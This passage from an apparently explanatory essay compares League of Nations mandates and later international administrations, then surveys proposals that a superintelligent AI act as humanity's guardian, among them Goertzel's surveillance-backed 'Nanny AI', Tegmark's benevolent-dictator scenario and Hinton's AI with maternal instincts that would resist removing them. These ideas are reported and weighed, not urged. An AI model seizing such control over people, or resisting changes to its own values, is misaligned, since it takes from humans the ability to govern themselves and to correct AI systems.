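Iraq became the first mandated territory to leave guardianship in 1932, and Palau left American guardianship in 1994. Article 22 had promised eventual independence only to the former Ottoman territories, but nearly all the other mandates became self-governing too. The clearest failure was in Palestine, which the promise covered. Arabs were the majority there throughout the mandate but never received a state.

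### Fourteen mandates, twenty-one territories

The table shows the years, to the nearest whole year, from when the Council's terms took effect until the end of the mandate or of any UN trusteeship that followed it. It leaves out the earlier military occupations, which lasted almost eight years in Togoland. Syria and Lebanon have no agreed end date, because the Free French proclaimed them independent in 1941 but French troops were still fighting in Syria in 1945. For both, the table uses April 1946, when the League's Assembly recognised that their mandates and Transjordan's had ended.

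Five of the fourteen mandates split into separate territories. Each of the five has a single row, but the totals below count its parts separately, giving 21 territories in all. "Vote" means the inhabitants voted directly on their territory's future. "Agreement" means the guardian settled the date and terms with local leaders, usually elected ones.

| Mandate | Class | Ended | Years | Main route out | Result |
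|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A | 1932 | 8 | Certified fit by the League | Independence |
| Palestine and Transjordan | A | Transjordan 1946, Palestine 1948 | 23 and 25 | Transjordan: agreement, by treaty. Palestine: withdrawal by the guardian | Transjordan independent; Israel in most of Palestine, no Arab state |
| Syria and Lebanon | A | 1946 | 23 | Revolt and war | Two independent states |
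| Tanganyika | B | 1961 | 39 | Agreement | Independence |
| Ruanda-Urundi | B | 1962 | 40 | Agreement | Two independent states |
| British Cameroons | B | 1961 | 39 | Vote | North joined Nigeria, south joined Cameroon |
| French Cameroons | B | 1960 | 37 | Agreement | Independence |
| British Togoland | B | 1957 | 35 | Vote | Joined Ghana |
| French Togoland | B | 1960 | 38 | Agreement | Independence |
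| South West Africa | C | 1990 | 69 | War | Independence |
| New Guinea | C | 1975 | 55 | Agreement | Joined Papua in a new state |
| Western Samoa | C | 1962 | 41 | Vote | Independence |
| Nauru | C | 1968 | 47 | Agreement | Independence |
| Pacific islands | C | 1990, Palau 1994 | 70 and 74 | Vote | Three states in free association with the United States, one US commonwealth |

Eight of the 21 territories left guardianship after a vote and eight by agreement. Revolt or war ended foreign rule in three, and Britain withdrew from Palestine without agreeing on a successor. Only Iraq left because an outside body had judged it fit for self-government. The League wrote its five conditions for every mandated territory but applied them in full only to Iraq.

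No court ruling or UN decision removed a guardian by itself. The General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa in 1966, but South Africa stayed there for another 23 years.

These labels simplify some of the endings. In the French Cameroons, France agreed on independence with leaders it favoured while fighting the party it had banned, and the war continued after 1960. Dupraz (2017), in *French and British Colonial Legacies in Education*, calls the death toll very controversial and puts the most reasonable estimates at 100,000 to 200,000. Counting this case as a revolt would raise the number of violent endings to four.

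Twelve territories became separate independent states. Four joined another country or territory, three became states in free association with the United States, and one became an American commonwealth. The mandate in Palestine ended in war. Of the eight territories that voted on their future, only Western Samoa chose full independence. The other seven became part of a larger country or tied themselves closely to one, partly because they were small and partly because some ballots did not offer separate independence.

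The Northern Mariana Islands became a self-governing commonwealth of the United States, their former guardian, according to the United Nations' *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination*. Their people are American citizens but cannot vote for president. This outcome does not fit the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, which states that all eleven trust territories became independent or voluntarily joined a neighbouring independent country. "Voluntarily" is also too strong a word for the south of British Togoland, where most voters opposed the merger with the Gold Coast.

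The length of guardianship closely followed the class of mandate. The A territories spent 8 to 25 years under guardians, the B territories 35 to 40 and the C territories 41 to 74. A defender of the system could say that a sound grading of peoples would produce this pattern, with the readiest leaving first.

But the drafters of 1919 had defined the C class mainly by geography, to suit the states that wanted those territories. The class included Western Samoa, even though Massey had described local government there. The guardians of the C territories also had strong reasons to stay. The United States wanted bases, Australia wanted cheap phosphate, and South Africa had treated South West Africa as its own land since 1915. These motives explain the long delays at least as well as the inhabitants' abilities do.

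The later stability of some former mandates is weak evidence for long guardianship. Nine A and B territories became independent states on their own, and five of them (Iraq, Syria, Togo, Rwanda and Burundi) had a successful coup within about eleven years of independence. None of the seven states that emerged from C mandates has had one, but five of those seven are small island countries without an army, so there were no soldiers to seize power. Long foreign rule was also not enough to prevent coups in Fiji, which had two in 1987 after 96 years as a British colony.

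### Compared with neighbouring colonies

If mandates sped up self-government, mandated territories should have become self-governing before nearby colonies under the same ruler. The next table compares the dates. It pairs Syria with Tunisia, a French protectorate on the other side of the Mediterranean, because France had no ordinary colony near Syria.

| Former mandate | Nearby territory of the same power | Difference |
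|---|---|---|
| Syria, April 1946 | Tunisia, March 1956 | Mandate ten years earlier |
| British Togoland, March 1957 | Gold Coast, March 1957 | Same day |
| French Cameroons, January 1960 | Gabon, August 1960 | Mandate seven months earlier |
| French Togoland, April 1960 | Dahomey, August 1960 | Mandate three months earlier |
| British Cameroons, June and October 1961 | Nigeria, October 1960 | Mandate eight and twelve months later |
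| Tanganyika, December 1961 | Uganda, October 1962 | Mandate ten months earlier |
| Ruanda-Urundi, July 1962 | Belgian Congo, June 1960 | Mandate two years later |
| Western Samoa, January 1962 | Cook Islands, August 1965, in free association | Mandate three and a half years earlier |
| New Guinea, September 1975 | Papua, September 1975 | Same day |
| Marshall Islands, December 1990 | Guam | Guam is still an American territory |

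In tropical Africa, mandate status made little difference to the date of independence. Some mandated territories became independent a few months before neighbouring colonies, and others became independent later. The gaps between mandates and other colonies are larger in the Middle East and the Pacific, but they have other possible causes. A British army was in Syria to restrain the French, and the United States has kept large military bases on Guam, which was never a mandate.

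The comparison may also understate the effect of the mandates, because territories influenced one another. France could hardly free Togo and then hold Dahomey, next door, for another twenty years. In 1931 its representative argued in Geneva that it would be hard to refuse Syria what the League allowed Iraq. If the mandates hastened independence everywhere, comparing neighbours would not reveal it. The influence could also run the other way. British Togoland left British rule when it did because the Gold Coast was about to become independent.

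Mandate status was not necessary for independence, since most colonies that became independent had never been mandates. The United Nations counts nearly 100 former colonies and trust territories that have joined it since 1945, and only about a sixth of them were once mandates.

### The quality of government

A mandate may still have improved the inhabitants' lives while it lasted. In *The Native Problem in Africa* (1928), the American political scientist Raymond Leslie Buell compared taxes, conscription and social services in French-ruled territories and concluded that people fared better under mandates than in ordinary colonies. He reported that even the most pro-French Africans in Lomé, the capital of French Togoland, said they would not live in Dahomey because their relatives there had to do military service.

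Ralph Bunche tested this claim in his 1934 doctoral dissertation, described in Robinson's *Ralph Bunche and African Studies* (2008). He chose French Togoland and Dahomey because France ruled both, so the mandate was the main legal difference between them. He read official records in Paris, London and Geneva and did fieldwork in both territories. He found little difference in how France ruled the two and argued that its economic interests had shaped its rule in each.

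Bunche also thought the best evidence was whether ordinary Togolese had noticed a change. He believed they had not, and that they saw the French merely as new administrators with "a new and strange language and a knack for collecting taxes". This does not fully answer Buell, because it compares French rule in Togoland with the German rule before it. People in Togoland could have found French rule no better than German rule and still have been better off than people in Dahomey.

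Buell was right about conscription. France drafted men in its West African colonies for three years' service, but the mandate exempted the Togolese. Dupraz finds a similar exemption in the French Cameroons. Men there could also pay instead of doing the ten days' labour a year that France demanded for local public works. But he adds that officials abused this system, and that France used conscripted, paid labourers in harsh conditions to build the railway from Douala to Yaoundé. The rule against conscription was specific and easy to check from Geneva, while the limits on forced labour depended on what officials did in remote districts.

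Modern economists have measured schooling more precisely by comparing people on either side of the borders that Britain and France drew through German Togoland and Kamerun. The borders cut through existing communities, so people living near them had been much alike before the partition. Later differences between the two sides probably come from how the two powers ruled.

In *Borders that Divide*, Cogneau and Moradi studied men who joined the British colonial army in the Gold Coast between 1908 and 1955. They treated a recruit as literate if he could sign his name on the enlistment papers. They compared recruits from British Togoland with recruits born nearby on the French side. They also separated men born before 1914 from those born between 1914 and 1930, who reached school age after the partition.

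In the south, the older men had similar literacy on both sides, but among the younger men literacy was 24 percentage points higher on the British side. In the north, where both powers restricted missionaries and built few schools, no gap opened. The recruits' heights, which reflect childhood nutrition, did not diverge anywhere.

Cogneau and Moradi attribute the gap partly to British and French policies towards mission schools. Britain subsidised the schools and let them teach in local languages. France required them to teach in French and follow the official curriculum. After France tightened the rules in 1929 and 1930, more than two thirds of them lost their authorisation, and France did not open enough state schools to replace them. The Gold Coast government also spent three or four times as much per inhabitant on education. Cogneau and Moradi could not determine how much of the gap came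 from this higher spending and how much from the mix of mission and state schools.

Army volunteers are not a cross-section of the population, and educated men in French Togoland may have had less reason to enlist in a British regiment. Cogneau and Moradi checked for this by leaving out recruits with skilled occupations and by adding Togolese volunteers from a French regiment, and the gap remained.

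Dupraz used census data for Cameroon. Among men who were of school age in the 1920s and 1930s, those born just on the British side of the border were about 10 percentage points more likely to have attended school and 7 points more likely to have finished primary school. By the 1950s France was spending much more, and boys on the French side were 4 points more likely to finish primary school. But people born on the British side in the 1970s were 9 points more likely to complete high school. Dupraz attributes this to the French practice of making weak pupils repeat a year, after which many drop out.

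The evidence on wealth is less clear. Lee and Schultz (2012), in *Comparing British and French Colonial Legacies*, found that rural households on the British side of the old border in Cameroon were richer and had better access to piped water, but found no such difference in towns. Dupraz, who had data on where people were born as well as where they lived, concluded that the wealth gap came from selective migration away from the border.

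Both sides of these borders were B mandates under almost the same terms and the same Commission, so the studies measure the effect of having Britain rather than France as guardian. They cannot isolate the effect of being a mandate, though two of Cogneau and Moradi's other findings are relevant to it.

They repeated their test at the old frontier between British Togoland, a mandate, and the Gold Coast, a colony, both ruled by Britain. Literacy on the two sides did not diverge to a statistically significant degree, and British Togoland rose to the colony's level. But Britain administered the two together, so the test provides little evidence of what a separately governed mandate might have achieved.

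They also looked at the Ivory Coast, an ordinary French colony on the other side of the Gold Coast. People born there near the border in the 1930s were much less educated than their neighbours in the Gold Coast, just as in French Togoland. Which country ruled a territory therefore seems to have mattered far more for schooling than whether it was a mandate. Nobody has comparable figures for land rights, forced labour or the fairness of courts, where the mandates' rules were more specific.

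### Rival verdicts

*Post-war Colonial Administration (Africa)*, on 1914-1918-online, reports that idealists between the wars saw the mandates as a decisive break with colonialism, while scholars of the 1960s and 1970s stressed how much of the old empires survived. In April 1945 Sean Lester, the League's last secretary-general, wrote in the preface to its study of the system that the hopes of 1920 had been "in large measure, realised". He thought that the inhabitants had gained rights and safeguards, and that governments had raised standards in other colonies too by exchanging information. When he wrote, only Iraq's mandate had ended. A University of Nottingham research group finds "no discernible progress towards self-government" in the African mandates.

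Michael Callahan, an American historian, comes closest to Lester's view. In *A Sacred Trust* (2004), he argues that international supervision made British and French rule in the African mandates more restrained. Events in Tanganyika support his argument. In the 1920s British ministers and white settlers wanted to join Tanganyika to Kenya and Uganda in a federation that the settlers hoped to dominate. The mandate gave opponents of the plan a legal argument, which Germany and the Commission used. In 1931 a parliamentary committee advised against the federation. Africans and Indians in the region also opposed it, so the mandate was only one obstacle.

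The Commission also had some influence in Ruanda-Urundi. Greenberg credits it with getting Belgium to provide some food during the famine there, though Belgium continued to use forced labour and told Geneva that the labour taught the discipline needed for self-rule. Pedersen told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that Callahan's books were "very good and detailed" but covered only the B mandates. Callahan's argument is harder to apply to South West Africa, where supervision did not prevent the attack on the Bondelswarts or, later, apartheid. The dates of independence are not evidence for or against his argument, because a guardian can rule with more restraint without leaving any sooner.

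The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments were a major cause of decolonisation, alongside economic and military pressures. In her account, the mandate system built such arguments into an institution. Governments had to report every year on the inhabitants' welfare, which forced them to defend practices they had previously taken for granted and let critics apply the same standards to other colonies.

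Nine of the 21 territories left guardianship between 1957 and 1962, the years when the General Assembly rejected fitness as a condition for independence. This fits Crawford's account, because a new moral standard would affect mandates and colonies alike. It equally fits the explanation that two world wars had weakened the empires and nationalist movements had made their territories harder to hold. South West Africa helps to distinguish between these explanations. South Africa faced more moral condemnation than any other guardian, but it left only after war and sanctions had made staying harder.

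Pedersen also stresses publicity, but she thinks the founders never intended the damage it did to empire. Her best example is Iraq, where Britain gave up the mandate partly to escape the Commission's questions and partly to save money.

Comparing territories cannot settle the matter, and Pedersen did not try to settle it that way. She said the territories were too different and the variables too many, so she studied issues that caused trouble in Geneva. This is a good way to find out how publicity worked when it did work, but it cannot show how often publicity failed, because it leaves out abuses that never reached Geneva.

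Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, questions what the territories gained by becoming sovereign. He came to the subject as a research assistant to Nauru's inquiry into its phosphate mining. He argues that the mandate system prepared peoples for political independence while fitting their economies into a world market on poor terms, so outsiders kept much of the real power. A related paper, *Globalization and its Discontents* (2016), traces the idea to the Berlin Conference, where the powers treated commerce as the way to bring civilisation to Africa.

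The "result" column of the table doesn't show this kind of dependence. Iraq became independent while foreign companies controlled its oil. The three freely associated states receive American money and leave their defence to the United States. Nauruans bought their phosphate business, and Nauru was briefly among the richest countries in the world per head. Then the phosphate ran low and the government lost much of the money through bad investments. The country has since relied heavily on payments from Australia, its former guardian, for holding asylum seekers.

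Ordinary colonies ended up in much the same position, which is a problem for Anghie's argument. Dahomey and the Gold Coast were never mandates, but they also became independent as exporters of a few crops. Dependence was not always permanent either, since Iraq took over its main oil company in 1972. Anghie's argument is stronger as an account of colonialism and international law in general, which is how he presents it, than as an explanation of what the mandates added.

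In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), a study of trusteeship from British India to the 1990s, William Bain argues that trusteeship is incompatible with human equality. A trustee claims to know what is good for other adults better than they do and rules them on that basis, which is insulting even if the trustee provides good schools and honest officials. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in 1793, when he called a paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable.

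Evidence about outcomes can test the usual reply to this moral claim, that some peoples were unable to govern themselves and needed help, though it cannot refute the claim itself. The record gives that reply little support. Guardians' interests and the bargaining of 1919 explain the length of guardianship better than any measure of ability does, and only one of the 21 territories ever passed an examination.

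A better objection to Bain is that some people wanted a guardian. The Assyrians asked the League for protection from the government of newly independent Iraq, and equality between peoples did not protect them. In 1959 voters in the northern British Cameroons chose to put off a decision on joining Nigeria, which meant staying under British trusteeship. When adults choose a guardian and can dismiss it, the arrangement is closer to hiring an agent than to being treated as a child, but none of the fourteen mandates began that way.

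## International administrations since 1995

The Trusteeship Council suspended its work in November 1994, and foreign administration returned thirteen months later in Bosnia. The United Nations began to govern Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, and in November 2025 the Security Council endorsed a foreign-led administration for Gaza. The governments behind these arrangements cited war and the collapse of government, and did not call the inhabitants backward. They promised security, democracy and human rights, whereas the League had promised civilisation.

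The comparison with a guardian survived this change of language. In *Saving Failed States* (1992), the former American diplomat Gerald Helman and the lawyer Steven Ratner noted that domestic law provides guardians for people who cannot look after themselves, and proposed a UN "conservatorship" for states in a similar condition. The old trusteeship system was unavailable because Article 78 of the UN Charter excludes territories that have become UN members. Ralph Wilde, a British legal scholar, argued in *International Territorial Administration* (2008) that the civilising mission had never ended, since foreign administrators still judged local government by an outside standard and took over where it fell short.

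Bosnia's international administration has already lasted longer than any of the A mandates, although it was set up in response to an emergency, which can pass much faster than a supposed stage of civilisation.

| | Bosnia | Kosovo | East Timor | Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since December 1995 | UN rule from June 1999; independence declared in 2008, supervised until 2012 | October 1999 to May 2002 | Since November 2025, largely on paper |
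| Who granted the power | The parties to the Dayton peace agreement; an international council widened it in 1997 | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council, endorsing an American plan |
| To whom the administrator answers | That council's Steering Board, with reports to the Security Council | UN Secretary-General and Security Council | UN Secretary-General and Security Council | The Board of Peace, chaired by Donald Trump, with reports to the Security Council |
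| Test for leaving | Five objectives and two conditions | Eight standards, later dropped in favour of talks on status | An elected assembly and a constitution | Reform of the Palestinian Authority |
| Who decides | The Steering Board | At first the UN and the main Western powers and Russia; in the end Kosovo's assembly and its foreign backers | The elected assembly proposed a date and the Security Council agreed | Not specified |

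### Bosnia: a High Representative with no closing date

The war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people. The Dayton agreement ended it and kept Bosnia as one state, but left most powers to two "entities", the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation. The agreement also provided for a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace.

At first the High Representative in Bosnia could do little more than mediate. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that oversees the Dayton agreement, met in Bonn and welcomed his intention to make binding decisions when Bosnian politicians could not agree. These "Bonn powers" allow him to impose laws and remove public officials, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). Bosnia's leaders had signed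 the Dayton agreement, but nobody asked Bosnians to approve this interpretation of it.

Carlos Westendorp, a Spanish diplomat, imposed a national flag in 1998 and removed the elected president of Republika Srpska a year later. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, dismissed 59 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials in one day over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects.

Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the High Representative's office to British rule in India in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003). They objected that the High Representative answered to no one in Bosnia, and that local politicians could leave unpopular decisions to him. Ashdown's defenders could point to the single army and state-wide tax authority that reluctant parliaments approved under heavy pressure from him. His successors used the powers much less, and reform slowed. Defenders can cite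 the slowdown as evidence that the powers were needed, and critics can cite it as evidence that politicians had come to rely on a foreign lawmaker.

In 2006 the Council planned to close the office in June 2007. It postponed the closure, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions, known as "5+2". The objectives are to settle the ownership of state property, settle the ownership of military property, complete the arrangements for the disputed district of Brčko, make public finances sustainable and entrench the rule of law. One condition was an association agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia signed in June 2008. The other is a favourable judgement of the overall situation by the Steering Board, so the Board could find Bosnia unready even if it met every other requirement.

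The property objective requires a law from the state parliament. Republika Srpska's leaders say the property belongs to the entities, and they have resisted such a law. Their resistance helps keep the office open, although they also want it closed.

Russia and China never accepted Christian Schmidt, the German politician who became High Representative in Bosnia in 2021 without the Security Council's endorsement, and neither did Republika Srpska (Security Council Report, 2025). According to Hadzovic's *Odlazak Nijemca koji je trajno promijenio BiH* (2026), Schmidt used the Bonn powers more intensively than anyone had in fifteen years. He changed the election law, and in 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, of defying his orders.

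Schmidt resigned in 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). He argued that his successor should keep the same powers until local politicians showed they were willing to pass state laws, according to Dnevni avaz's *Šmit otkrio zašto je stvarno napustio BiH* (2026). Under this test, a foreigner may keep making laws because Bosnians do not make them, which Knaus and Martin thought the powers encouraged Bosnians not to do. Ferstl's *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (2026) reported that Wolfgang Petritsch, who held Schmidt's office from 1999 to 2002, was among those who questioned whether it should continue.

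The Steering Board then could not agree on a successor. Spahic's *Europe and US clash over name* (2026) describes how the United States insisted on an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, but most EU members would not accept him. On 30 June the Board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative. He has all the powers of the office, according to Federalna's *PIC bez dogovora o novom visokom predstavniku, Crishock ostaje na čelu OHR-a* (2026). Russia replied that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting post and that the Security Council must approve any appointment.

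Crishock was still in charge on 2 December 2026. After the Steering Board's members met in Sarajevo that day, he called a state property law an urgent obligation and urged progress on "5+2", according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026). Bosnians had voted in general elections on 4 October, but they had no vote on who should be High Representative. The governments that chose the High Representative were deadlocked over their own rivalries.

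### Kosovo: standards before status

Kosovo was a Serbian province with a large Albanian majority. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians. As those forces began to withdraw that June, the Security Council passed Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under a UN mission but left open whether it would become independent. The head of the mission held all legislative and executive power. Kosovo elected an assembly in 2001, but he could overrule it, and he kept control of the police and courts.

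In April 2002 the mission's third head, the German diplomat Michael Steiner, told the Security Council that Kosovo had to meet certain standards before anyone discussed its status. The eight standards covered democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade and the future of a civil emergency corps made up mostly of former guerrillas. The list was longer than the League's 1931 conditions and gave more attention to minorities.

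Steiner's policy of "standards before status" relied on Kosovo Albanians' hope of independence to make them treat Serbs better. But no one had promised them independence in return. The UN was also testing a territory that the UN itself governed, so if UN police and judges failed to protect Serbs, that counted against Kosovo's readiness.

On 17 March 2004 Albanian media reported that Serbs had chased three Albanian boys into a river, where they drowned. UN investigators later found no evidence for the story. Over two days crowds attacked Serbs, Roma and UN property across Kosovo, where NATO still had about 17,000 soldiers. Nineteen people died, about 4,100 fled, and rioters burned hundreds of homes and some thirty Orthodox churches and monasteries.

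The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to review the policy. That summer Eide concluded that "standards before status" had lost credibility, and proposed concentrating on a few urgent priorities. In a second report in October 2005, he found that Kosovo had met the standards unevenly and that the outlook for Serbs and other minorities was grim. He still recommended starting talks on status, because he thought further delay was unlikely to produce better results.

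Many Serbs concluded that the March 2004 riots had won Albanians the talks that had been withheld until they met the standards. Eide thought that uncertainty about the future had itself become dangerous. Both can be true, and together they undermine any fitness test that a guardian applies to protect a minority. The Albanian majority failed the test badly in the riots, and that failure hastened the end of the administration.

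The UN's mediator, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended supervised independence for Kosovo in 2007, but Russia blocked the plan in the Security Council. Kosovo's leaders declared independence in February 2008 with support from the United States and much of Europe, and foreign supervision ended in September 2012. Serbia still does not recognise Kosovo's independence.

### East Timor: out in under three years

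The people of East Timor had settled their territory's status before the UN took charge. Indonesia had occupied this former Portuguese colony since 1975. In August 1999 the UN held a vote in which 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and wrecked most of the territory's buildings and services. An Australian-led force restored order, and in October the Security Council gave a UN mission full power to make laws and govern.

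Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the Brazilian who led the UN mission in East Timor, at first shared little of its power. In *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000), Jarat Chopra, who had resigned as head of the mission's district administration, compared the mission's position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch. Timorese leaders made similar complaints. In July 2000 Vieira de Mello formed a cabinet of four Timorese and four foreigners, and an assembly elected in August 2001 wrote a constitution. The Security Council agreed to the assembly's request that independence begin on 20 May 2002, after two years and seven months of UN government.

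The last UN peacekeepers left Timor-Leste in 2005. In March 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of the army, who had gone on strike over alleged discrimination against men from the west of the country. Fighting then broke out among soldiers, police and armed civilians, killing at least 37 people and driving about 150,000 from their homes. In May the government asked for help, and troops arrived from Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal. A new UN mission stayed until the end of 2012.

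The UN administration had itself created the army, largely from former guerrillas, and a police force that included men who had served under Indonesia. Many people took the crisis as proof that the UN had left too soon, but a longer stay would have helped only if the UN had noticed and corrected the rivalry it had created between the two forces. Unlike the earlier administration, the foreigners who returned in 2006 came at the invitation of an elected government. The prime minister, Mari Alkatiri, resigned that June because of the crisis, but another Timorese, José Ramos-Horta, replaced him, and the country has since changed governments through elections.

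### Gaza: the Board of Peace

The Islamist movement Hamas had controlled Gaza since 2007. Its October 2023 attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel. By the time a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinians killed in the war that followed.

On 17 November 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The Council welcomed the Board of Peace, chaired by President Trump, as a transitional administration for Gaza. The Board is to remain until the Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" a reform programme and can take back control. The resolution does not specify who will judge whether the Authority has met these conditions. It authorises the Board until the end of 2027 and requests a report every six months. It also states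 that once the reforms and rebuilding have advanced, the conditions "may finally be in place" for a path to Palestinian self-determination and statehood.

The wording again ties self-determination to performance, a link that Resolution 1514 was meant to end in 1960. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice had advised that Israel, as the occupying power, could not attach conditions to the Palestinians' right to self-determination.

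Under the charter that Trump and other leaders signed in January 2026, he remains chairman of the Board of Peace until he resigns or becomes incapacitated, and its decisions need his approval. A second body deals with Gaza itself. The Board of Peace's page *Gaza Executive Board* lists fourteen members, including Turkey's foreign minister, Egypt's intelligence chief, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and an Israeli-Cypriot businessman, and describes none of them as Palestinian. Palestinians are to run public services through a committee of technocrats supervised by the Board of Peace.

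Russia's ambassador compared the plan to the British mandate for Palestine, in which the Palestinians' opinion had not counted. In October 2025, UN human rights experts had called the proposed Board reminiscent of colonial practices. Hassan (2026), in *The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza*, accuses the Board of drawing up plans for "voluntary emigration" and the confiscation of land. She also quotes Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's Bulgarian High Representative for Gaza, as calling a better future for Palestinians his "north star".

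Defenders prefer to compare the Board with the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor. They stress that the Board is temporary, that Palestinians will do the daily work of government, and that the Palestinian Authority and several Arab states welcomed the resolution. Hamas rejected it. Gaza's inhabitants have not voted on the plan and have not elected a parliament since 2006.

The critics' comparison is fair on the question of consent. But Britain governed Palestine with its own army and civil service, while the Board had not yet managed to bring its administrators into Gaza a year after the resolution. The Board reached a disarmament agreement with Hamas in the summer of 2026. Israel rejected the accompanying road map, and the Board replied that it did not yet need Israel's acceptance, according to Nerozzi (2026), in *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan*.

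On 29 November 2026 Israel's security cabinet approved the entry of an international force, which Israel's foreign minister said would come from Morocco and Uganda. An Israeli official insisted that the force would only oversee Hamas's disarmament and would not monitor the Israeli army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan*. The Palestinian committee was still waiting for permission to enter. Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) reported that on 30 November Mladenov told the Security Council that Israel and Hamas were both to blame for the delays, and that there would be "no transitional administration to deploy" if the ceasefire collapsed. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denied causing delays and blamed Hamas.

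### Deadlines, elections and outside review

Deadlines shortened foreign rule only when the administrators could not easily cancel them. The Steering Board set a date for closing the High Representative's office in Bosnia, then dropped the date. The UN kept to its date for ending its rule in East Timor because an elected assembly had asked for that date and the UN did not want to stay.

How long an international administration lasts depends heavily on whether it continues or expires when nobody acts. Resolution 1244 keeps the UN mission in Kosovo going until the Security Council decides otherwise, so Russia's veto could preserve it on paper after Kosovo had declared independence. Gaza has the opposite rule, as Somaliland did in the 1950s. The Board's authorisation lapses after 2027 unless the Council renews it, and any permanent member could block renewal. That is a stronger limit than any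 mandate contained, but expiry would end only the Council's approval. The Board would still have its own charter, and Israel would still control the crossings.

Elections affected how international administration ended in Kosovo and East Timor because they produced leaders who could claim to speak for the territory and demand independence. They have had less effect in Bosnia, which is already independent and has held regular elections since 1996. Its voters disagree about the High Representative, and their parliament can't dismiss him.

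Courts and complaints panels had almost no effect on when foreign rule ended. Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that officials dismissed under the Bonn powers must have some remedy. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, then High Representative, responded by barring anyone from challenging his decisions in Bosnian courts without his consent. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints from 26 of the people Ashdown had dismissed, because it attributed the dismissals to the United Nations, which is outside its jurisdiction.

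In Kosovo, the UN set up a panel in 2006 to hear human rights complaints against its mission. The panel found violations in many cases but could only recommend remedies, and when it closed ten years later, the mission had not compensated any complainants. Eide's reviews had far more influence, but Annan commissioned the first only after the riots. Resolution 2803 provides for reports on Gaza to the Security Council, but not for a court, panel or right of petition through which Gazans could complain about the Board.

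## Proposals that AI systems should act as humanity's guardians

The guardians in the mandates, the trust territories and the later administrations were governments or international officials. Some AI researchers, philosophers and bloggers have considered giving a similar role to AI systems, with all of humanity as the ward. Most have in mind a "superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. They disagree about how much power it should hold, whether people could take that power back, and whether the guardianship would ever end.

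### Pets, nannies and dictators

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told *Life* magazine that people might never regain control once computers had it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) treats the remark as a warning about even the best outcome.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed in 2012 that people consider building an AI guardian. His "Nanny AI" would be somewhat smarter than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent people from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, until they understood them better. Goertzel wanted it to avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand power to a more intelligent AI rather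 than return it to people.

The physicist Max Tegmark described several possible AI rulers in *Life 3.0* (2017), without recommending any of them. In one scenario, a "benevolent dictator" ends poverty and disease, enforces strict rules and divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life. Most people approve, though some find life empty because they cannot shape their own society. In another, a "protector god" helps people so discreetly that they still feel in control and many doubt that it exists.

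### Mothers and parents

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He expected that an AI with such instincts would not want to remove them, because it would not want people to die. He admitted he did not know how to build one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

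Unlike Tegmark's dictator scenario, Hinton's comparison gives the weaker party some control. A baby can make its mother feed it, but she makes nearly every other decision about its life.

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, extended the comparison to the rest of childhood. Good parents protect their children from disaster, let them make small mistakes and withdraw help as they learn. The AI would likewise give people more freedom as civilisation matured. The writer rejected the more common image of AI as humanity's child because it suggests AI will naturally replace its parents.

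This is the only one of these proposals in which the ward grows up. However, people might not catch up with an AI as children normally do with their parents, because the AI might keep improving faster than they do. If its greater ability justified the guardianship at the start, it could still justify it a thousand years later.

In *On visions of a good future for humanity* (January 2026), the economist Jakub Growiec asks what goals a superintelligence in control of the world would need for people to have a good future. He answers with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Growiec thinks an answer probably exists, but that nobody can know it completely, partly because nobody knows which technologies will become possible.

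Growiec thinks people generally try to gain as much control over their surroundings as they can, so humanity would want to command as much of the universe as possible "while not being subordinated to anyone or anything else". If he is right, a guardian that gave humanity what it wanted would have to stop ruling it. He also expects that one of a handful of company heads or politicians will decide to launch a superintelligence on humanity's behalf but without its consent.

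### The case for handing off

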